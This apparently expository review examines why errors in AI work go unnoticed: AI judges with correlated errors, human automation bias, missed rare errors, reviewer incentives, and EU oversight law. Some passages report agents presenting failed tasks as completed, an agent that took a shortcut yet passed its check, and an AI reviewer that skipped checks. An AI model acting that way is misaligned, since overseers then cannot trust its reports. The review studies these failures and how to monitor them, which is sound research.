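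A user who can't see the gaps between an AI's knowledge points has to delegate everything or nothing, whereas one who can see them can delegate tasks that fall in short gaps and avoid delegating those in long ones. Suppose the knowledge points are random and the AI is just reliable enough that a user who can't see the gaps breaks even by delegating everything. Gans's formulas imply that a user who can see how uncertain each answer is would delegate about 62% of tasks. The average gain across all tasks, counting those not delegated as zero, would be about a third of the value of a perfect answer. An agent's stated confidence could in principle reveal the gaps, but on τ-bench most agents' confidence ratings identified failures no better than chance.

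The results depend on different assumptions. The inspection paradox requires only uneven gaps and tasks that are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. The second condition is doubtful, because people probably ask most often about common topics, which training probably covers better. A walker who spent 80% of the time on the short spans would experience an average span of 3.2 meters, less than the engineer's 5. But a user who turns to AI mainly for unusual problems could be worse off than Gans assumes.

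The exact doubling holds only if knowledge points are scattered at random. The constant ratio holds only if new points leave the pattern of gaps unchanged, which won't be true if developers concentrate on known weaknesses. The error formula assumes that answers vary randomly between the points and that the AI makes the best possible estimate from what it knows. Real tasks also differ in more than one way, but Gans argues that the paradox still holds.

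### Mistakes on easy tasks

If people expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do, a mistake on an easy task should damage their trust more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each one it got right.

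More mistakes led to lower bids, with averages of $0.27 after one mistake, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But people who saw mistakes on easy diagrams bid only slightly less than those who saw them on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

The kind of mistake may still matter. The team designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but two extra mistakes lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, and the results can't rule out that the kind of mistake has an effect of that size. Mistakes on easy diagrams did make a significant difference to people's answers on a questionnaire about how useful they expect AI to be. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five mistakes on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis,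 so it needs a fresh test.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly people can see what a tool can and can't do. People readily use a calculator, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it does. In the experiment, the mistakes were all at one end of the difficulty scale and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to learn. Real failures rarely follow such a simple pattern. The team proposes a follow-up in which mistakes depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a label, and expects that to reduce reliance more.

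The average bid also shows only how much people trusted the tool overall. It doesn't show the most useful information, which is whether they trusted it on the right diagrams. Participants bid on a mixture of easy and hard diagrams. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy ones should bid less for those and more for the rest, so their average might hardly change.

### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

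People learn from feedback about an AI system's overall accuracy. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. On average, participants who never saw the true scores estimated that the AI scored 3.0 points higher than they did, and that the other person scored 0.8 points higher. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less across subjects.

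Participants who did see the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Feedback seems to have removed most of the misplaced trust, but by the end they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

In ordinary use the feedback is much worse, because nobody tells users the true score. Users count the errors they miss as successes, so longer use can make them more certain of an accuracy estimate that is too high. They may also miss more errors in subjects they know less about. A contracts lawyer who asks a model about both contracts and tax will probably spot more of its errors about contracts, and may conclude that it is better at tax.

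*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues that people can trust AI too much or too little, and that repeated use can't fully correct these misjudgments. Watching a system perform can turn too much trust into too little. In a 2015 study the paper cites, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Learning which tasks a system fails on takes far more evidence than learning its average reliability. Gans shows that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. If a model fails on 5% of one kind of task, a user has to check 59 results to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For 50 kinds of task, that is almost 3,000 results. The developer may well replace the model before one person has checked that many, and the new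 version may fail on different tasks. An organisation with 300 users could check that many results if each user checked about ten, provided someone can establish whether each result was right.

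## Why a second AI misses the first one's errors

Few organisations can spare hundreds of people for checking, so many use another AI system instead. An *AI judge* is a language model used to assess whether another model's work is correct. In tests by Advani, a judge took about four seconds to assess a customer-service transcript, so it can check every conversation more cheaply than any human team could. Developers also use AI judges to grade answers during training and to score models on benchmarks.

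Using a second model to judge the first works best if their errors are independent, meaning that the judge is no more likely to be wrong on cases the first model got wrong. Two systems have *correlated errors* if they are wrong on the same cases more often than independent systems would be. Language models could easily have correlated errors, since they learn from much of the same text and developers train them in similar ways.

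### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the team took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models picked the same wrong option.

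When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 13% of the time on Hugging Face and 33% on HELM. The chance rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

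Suppose a model has answered 100 four-option questions wrongly, and the judge checks it by answering each question itself and approving the model's answer if the two match. If the judge also gets 50 of the questions wrong and picks the same wrong option as the model on 60% of those, it approves 30 errors. If its wrong answers matched the model's only by chance, one time in three, it would approve about 17.

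Even the figure of 17 reflects some shared weakness, because the judge was wrong on half of the questions the model missed. If the judge were 80% accurate overall and its errors were independent of the model's, it would be wrong on only 20 of those questions and would approve about 7 of the model's wrong answers. The miss rate therefore depends on whether the two systems fail on the same questions and, when they do, whether they choose the same wrong answer. The 42% and 60% figures measure only the second factor.

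### How judges distort a ranking

Kim and colleagues also scored models by whether their answers matched a judge's. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The table shows why, using invented numbers. It assumes that the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and that, when the judge and the model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

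| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50 | 90 |
| Correct, and the judge is also correct | 45 | 75 |
| Correct, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong, with the same wrong answer as the judge | 9 | 3 |
| Score from the judge | 54 | 78 |

The weaker model gains 9 points because the judge marks their shared errors as correct, and loses 5 because the judge marks some correct answers wrong. The stronger model gains 3 points and loses 15 for the same reasons. As a result, the real gap of 40 points between the models appears as 24, and a perfect model would score only 80.

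Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested a more typical arrangement, in which the judge reads a written answer and marks it right or wrong without an answer key. They measured how alike two models are with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses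 the probability each model assigns to every option.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

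Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They caution that their evidence is correlational. To show that similarity causes the favoritism, they would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Shared blind spots or tempting questions

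Models could also agree on a wrong answer because the question makes it tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their chance baseline treats all wrong options alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the errors of the other 36 models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected, scoring about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, this figure also includes any tendency to fail on the same hard questions.

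Some of the overlap in models' errors may have little to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for particular answer letters. That pattern came mostly from one very small model, but it shows that multiple-choice tests can create error patterns that might not appear in ordinary work.

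A second model approves the first one's error whether the two share a gap in knowledge or a tempting wrong answer misleads them both, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

Current models' errors also overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 labeled pairs. The three judges were 91–93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right only about two-thirds of the time.

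Mistakes in the labels could account for much of that 0.56. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same error. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge actually erred on 4% of pairs, independently of the others. Each would appear to be about 91% accurate, and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.51. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for ten open-model judges as a group. Those judges already disagreed with over a third of the labels, so a few bad labels would matter much less.

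On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the three leading models were only 71% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A few bad labels can't explain that, although people may reasonably disagree about which answer is safer.

### What a panel of judges adds

If one judge shares the first model's errors, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. The value of the extra votes depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

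effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three leading models, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. The formula measures the independent evidence in the votes, not how often the majority will be right. On the safety dataset, the majority of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

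*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. On a similar dataset, the panel scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2%.

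The same thing happens with legal questions. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of its questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.

People's errors seem to be less correlated than AI models' errors. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes in Kohli's data, although a standard based on human majority opinion may favor them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, probably on different questions. The choice of questions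 affects the correlation because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction.

### Judges that trust the signs of success

A judge can miss the first model's errors even if it doesn't share them, because it can mistake signs of success for success. Advani gave five judge models recorded runs from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The main comparison used about 95 false successes and 105 real ones.

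Advani used *AUROC*, the same kind of score as the pneumonia network's (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), to measure how reliably the judges were more suspicious of false successes than of real ones. The judges received various instructions, including a checklist and an order to go through the conversation turn by turn. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but none of the leading 2026 models, which might do better.

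The judges rated transcripts with phrases like "has been processed" as more complete than transcripts in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of what had happened. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, every judge rated the honest ones as more suspicious. A developer who used such a judge as a grader in training would reward an agent for hiding a failure.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. In another test, Advani gave that judge the full task specification, and it scored 0.63. The specification describes what should have changed in the database, but the judge couldn't see the database, so it still had to infer from the transcript whether the change had happened.

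Simple classifiers did much better. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in runs already labelled as false or real successes, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. A judge applies a general idea of what finished work looks like, and a false success fits that idea. A trained classifier instead learns which details go with failure in one setting, even if those details don't indicate failure elsewhere.

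Advani had used phrases in the closing message to decide which failures were false successes, so testing a classifier on that message risked circularity. But a classifier that never saw the message scored 0.924 on a random split of the runs, almost the same as one that saw only the message, which scored 0.934.

These classifiers learn details specific to one setting, so they need labelled examples from each new setting. A classifier trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. Changes in the agent's style can also mislead a classifier. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident tone, both classifiers and judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases.

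Advani reports that when each system flagged 10% of runs for review, a classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could therefore have caught only about a fifth of its false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people review, not to replace the reviewers.

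The other weak comparison comes from AppWorld, the benchmark in which agents operate apps through code. Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. Judges that read logs of the agents' actions scored at most 0.54, while a classifier scored 0.95. But both groups had failed, so a judge that correctly marked every run as incomplete would score 0.5. The judges' low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether they can detect failure. The classifier could predict which failed runs an agent would call successful, but this comparison didn't test whether it could tell those runs from real successes.

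### The case for AI judges

An AI judge with a high miss rate can still find far more errors than human reviewers do, because it reads everything. Suppose an organisation's agents make 1,000 errors a month. An AI judge that misses 30% of them catches 700. Human reviewers who miss only 10% but have time to read 5% of the work catch 45. A second AI judge with the same miss rate would catch 210 of the 300 errors the first one missed if its misses were independent of the first's, but it might catch very few if it had the same blind spots.

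A model can also predict what most people think better than one person can. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview (*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*). Its predictions were closer to the average rating than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of them.

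The comparison was uneven because the models had to predict the average rating, while people gave their own. The models also shared systematic errors, and some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. It predicted a rating of 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. Still, an organisation that wants to know whether most customers would find a message rude might do better with a model than with a single reviewer.

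Judges also do better on some tasks than others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems and check each other's answers. They measured *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the invented example from the start, 80% of all the work and about 88% of the accepted work was right, so the gain would be about 8 points. Gains were highest in mathematics and logic. This makes sense for a puzzle like Sudoku, where checking a completed grid against the rules is much easier than solving the puzzle.

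Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. This seems to conflict with Hossain and colleagues' finding that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider. But Hossain and colleagues compared judges with each other, whereas Lu and colleagues varied how closely the judge resembled the model it was checking. Lu and colleagues also used smaller, older models, whose families may have differed more than leading models do now.

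Choosing a judge because it is different can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. Tieman and Markou propose looking for suitable pairs with a compression program that measures how much structure two models' writing has in common. The least similar fifth of pairs had about half the excess shared errors of the most similar fifth, but nobody has yet tested whether choosing judges this way catches more mistakes.

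### Giving the judge different evidence

A judge can also have different information from the first model. In Cao and colleagues' study, the judge that looked for corrupt successes was rarely wrong when it reported a violation, though it may have missed others. It could compare the agent's actions with a written rule, whereas Advani's judges had to decide from a transcript whether the database had changed.

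A lookup is better evidence of whether a database has changed than another opinion. If an agent says it has refunded $686, a short program can search for the payment, and there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistake as the agent. Advani recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high. Similarly, a judge that runs code can observe a fault that it might have missed when reading the code.

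A lookup shows only whether the refund exists. If the agent misread the fare rules and refunded $686 when the customer was owed $400, the record will still match the agent's report. An AI judge may then misread the rules in the same way and approve the payment.

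## Why human reviewers miss errors, and the laws that rely on them

A person who knew the fare rules could still have stopped the $686 refund. Many organisations rely on such a person to approve an AI system's work, as Ontario did when it told doctors to review their AI scribes' notes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then rely on the same operators to notice when the automation fails. The operators get little practice at the work once it is automated. They also struggle to notice rare events, because even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

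### Accepting a wrong suggestion

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

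| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column includes any help from correct suggestions, so the drop doesn't show how much worse a wrong suggestion is than no suggestion. The researchers also invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the figures don't apply to any real product.

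*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI. Nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without the AI's marks. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the false marks. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, but the mammography study also found that experience helped. The two studies differ on how much it helped.

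People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

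Both kinds of error occurred in a randomised trial of an AI tool for diagnosing lung tissue. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers made 5,264 diagnoses with the tool's help and also diagnosed the cases without it. With the tool, they corrected a wrong diagnosis 9.1% of the time and changed a right one to a wrong one 0.6% of the time. The readers gave the same wrong answer as the tool in 93 of the 120 cases it got wrong, so as a check on the AI they missed about 78% of its errors. But in 81 of those 93 cases they had also been wrong without the tool, so they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the tool's wrong one only 12 times. Most of the misses came from cases that were difficult for both the readers and the AI, much like the correlated errors of two AI models.

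Judging by the same figures, the readers would have been more accurate if they had accepted every prediction. With the tool's help they were right about 91% of the time, while the tool's predictions were right about 98% of the time. The readers corrected at most 27 of its errors and gave a wrong diagnosis in at least 340 cases where it was right. An organisation that looked only for automation bias in this trial would miss the larger source of error, which was readers departing from correct predictions.

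Automation bias also depends on who the reviewers are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and many still followed the wrong suggestions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

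Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors had a chatbot's assessment and others didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' clinical notes apart. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

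### Missing what is rare

Even without bad advice, reviewers can miss errors simply because errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. One of the service's fourteen radiologists read each case. Nine months later, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

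The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were visible, since each was later found by at least one of the six radiologists and seven were found by all six. Evans and colleagues think that people who expect few cancers stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. If so, false alarms should be less common in the clinic. They were (20% against 27% in the session), but that difference could be due to chance.

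The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people who know they are being tested may try harder.

A laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues avoids this problem by changing only how often the target appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the miss rates, from which the last column follows:

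| Share of cases with a target | Targets missed | Undetected targets per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewing its work becomes more like the task in the bottom row. If reviewers of AI output behave as these participants did, a fiftyfold fall in errors would reduce undetected errors only about twelvefold.

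Rarity doesn't matter equally in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity, even among novices, perhaps because its targets were fairly easy to see. Reviewers may therefore notice a garbled word in a transcript however rare such errors are, but still miss an invented sentence in good English.

Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of them, even though the students knew the proportion. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.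 Voting reduced errors when the images were closer to evenly split between cancerous and normal.

### Losing the skill to object

Bainbridge's point about practice now has some direct evidence from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the live video. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors were experienced, so a lack of training doesn't explain the drop.

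This was an observational study, and other things could have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when there were none. That would still be a problem, but easier to reverse. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not whether they became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

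The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends the concern to office work, with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The lawyer might become less able to notice when a clause is missing. This is an opinion piece and does not measure that loss. It proposes regular practice without the system, which has a precedent in aviation, where pilots have to keep flying without the autopilot. People who join a profession after AI has taken over the drafting could be worse off than the lawyer, since they would have no earlier skill to maintain.

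### Too little time, information or authority

Even skilled reviewers can't correct an error they don't notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a *silent defect*, one that produced no visible failure. Participants often felt very confident after missing a defect, and learning the outcome of earlier rounds didn't correct this. A visible failure may have made them more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the pattern is reported as suggestive. If it is real, an agent that occasionally fails visibly could keep its reviewers more alert than one that rarely does.

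Agents usually provide a record of their steps, but the record can be too long to use. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 analysis from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents given a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people on this kind of record and found that they missed small errors with large effects.

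Reviewers can sometimes find an error only by reading the record of an agent's steps. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on fruit fly data. One task was to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the record. This was a corrupt success, as defined earlier, and a reviewer who saw only the final numbers could not have detected it.

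Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, their revised estimate crossed the study's 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so wrong changes occurred in about 7% of all assessments. That rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure the experts' estimates seemed to end up further from the truth. After the data were filtered, too few assessments remained for a proper statistical test.

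These experiments didn't vary whether the reviewer had the authority to disagree. Passi and Singh discuss that authority as an organisational question. Someone has to decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone acts on it. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

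### Paying someone to look

Careful review takes effort, and reviewers have little reason to make that effort when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer is paid only for the errors they find, and each check takes $1 worth of effort and catches any error present. If one case in 20 is wrong, the reviewer makes an average of 20 checks per error found, so the reward must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it must be at least $1,000. The organisation pays about $1 per case either way, but in the second case it finds one-fiftieth as many errors. If each of those errors would do less than $1,000 of damage, paying for review is not worthwhile.

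Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a harsher version of the problem, which they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat it as a special case of a more general result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e corrects a share q(e) of its errors. The accuracy of the finished work is then

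accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

The organisation can't observe the reviewer's effort, so it pays for correct results. But nearly all results are correct whether or not the reviewer looks. The same $1 check raises the chance of a correct result only by p, so the pay per correct result must be at least $1/p. That is again $20 when p is 5% and $1,000 when p is 0.1%. The organisation now owes this amount for every correct result, including those the AI got right by itself. When p is 0.1%, it would pay about $1,000 per case to get $1 worth of effort.

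Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear scheme of this kind, the expected pay for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking a random sample of results doesn't avoid this, since most of the sample will be correct too. They also show that under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as the AI improves, although their lower bound for the general case grows much more slowly. When the error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 1,000, that bound rises by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 50 for linear pay. Planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught would work, because the bonus wouldn't depend on how often the AI fails.

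Paying reviewers only for real errors they find also keeps the total cost down, because they earn nothing for a correct final result if the AI was already right. However, a reviewer could wait weeks for a $1,000 reward and would have a reason to report errors that don't exist.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm might rationally delay adopting the AI instead, use it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reports a result similar to the last option. In its model, an organisation that needs a person's effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability. Wharton's summary also suggests an option with fewer drawbacks, using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably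 bad at others so that people know where to look, though jagged performance makes this difficult.

The models fit data labelling and content moderation better than medicine or law, where few people are paid for each error they find and many would check carefully out of duty or fear of a lawsuit. But checking still takes time from other work, so even a conscientious reviewer has to decide how much of it is worth doing.

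AI reviewers can also miss errors because they don't check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked a Claude model to review financial figures in AI-written drafts, with a stated error rate and stated costs. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where checking began to cost more than it was expected to save. All 20 times it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so its failures came from not looking. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, who may well check some items and skip others.

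### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

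Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

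The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but they can then usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

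A decision that a person makes with a computer's help falls outside Article 22, so organisations have a reason to add a reviewer in name only. Regulators don't accept such reviewers. The World Economic Forum piece explains that the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

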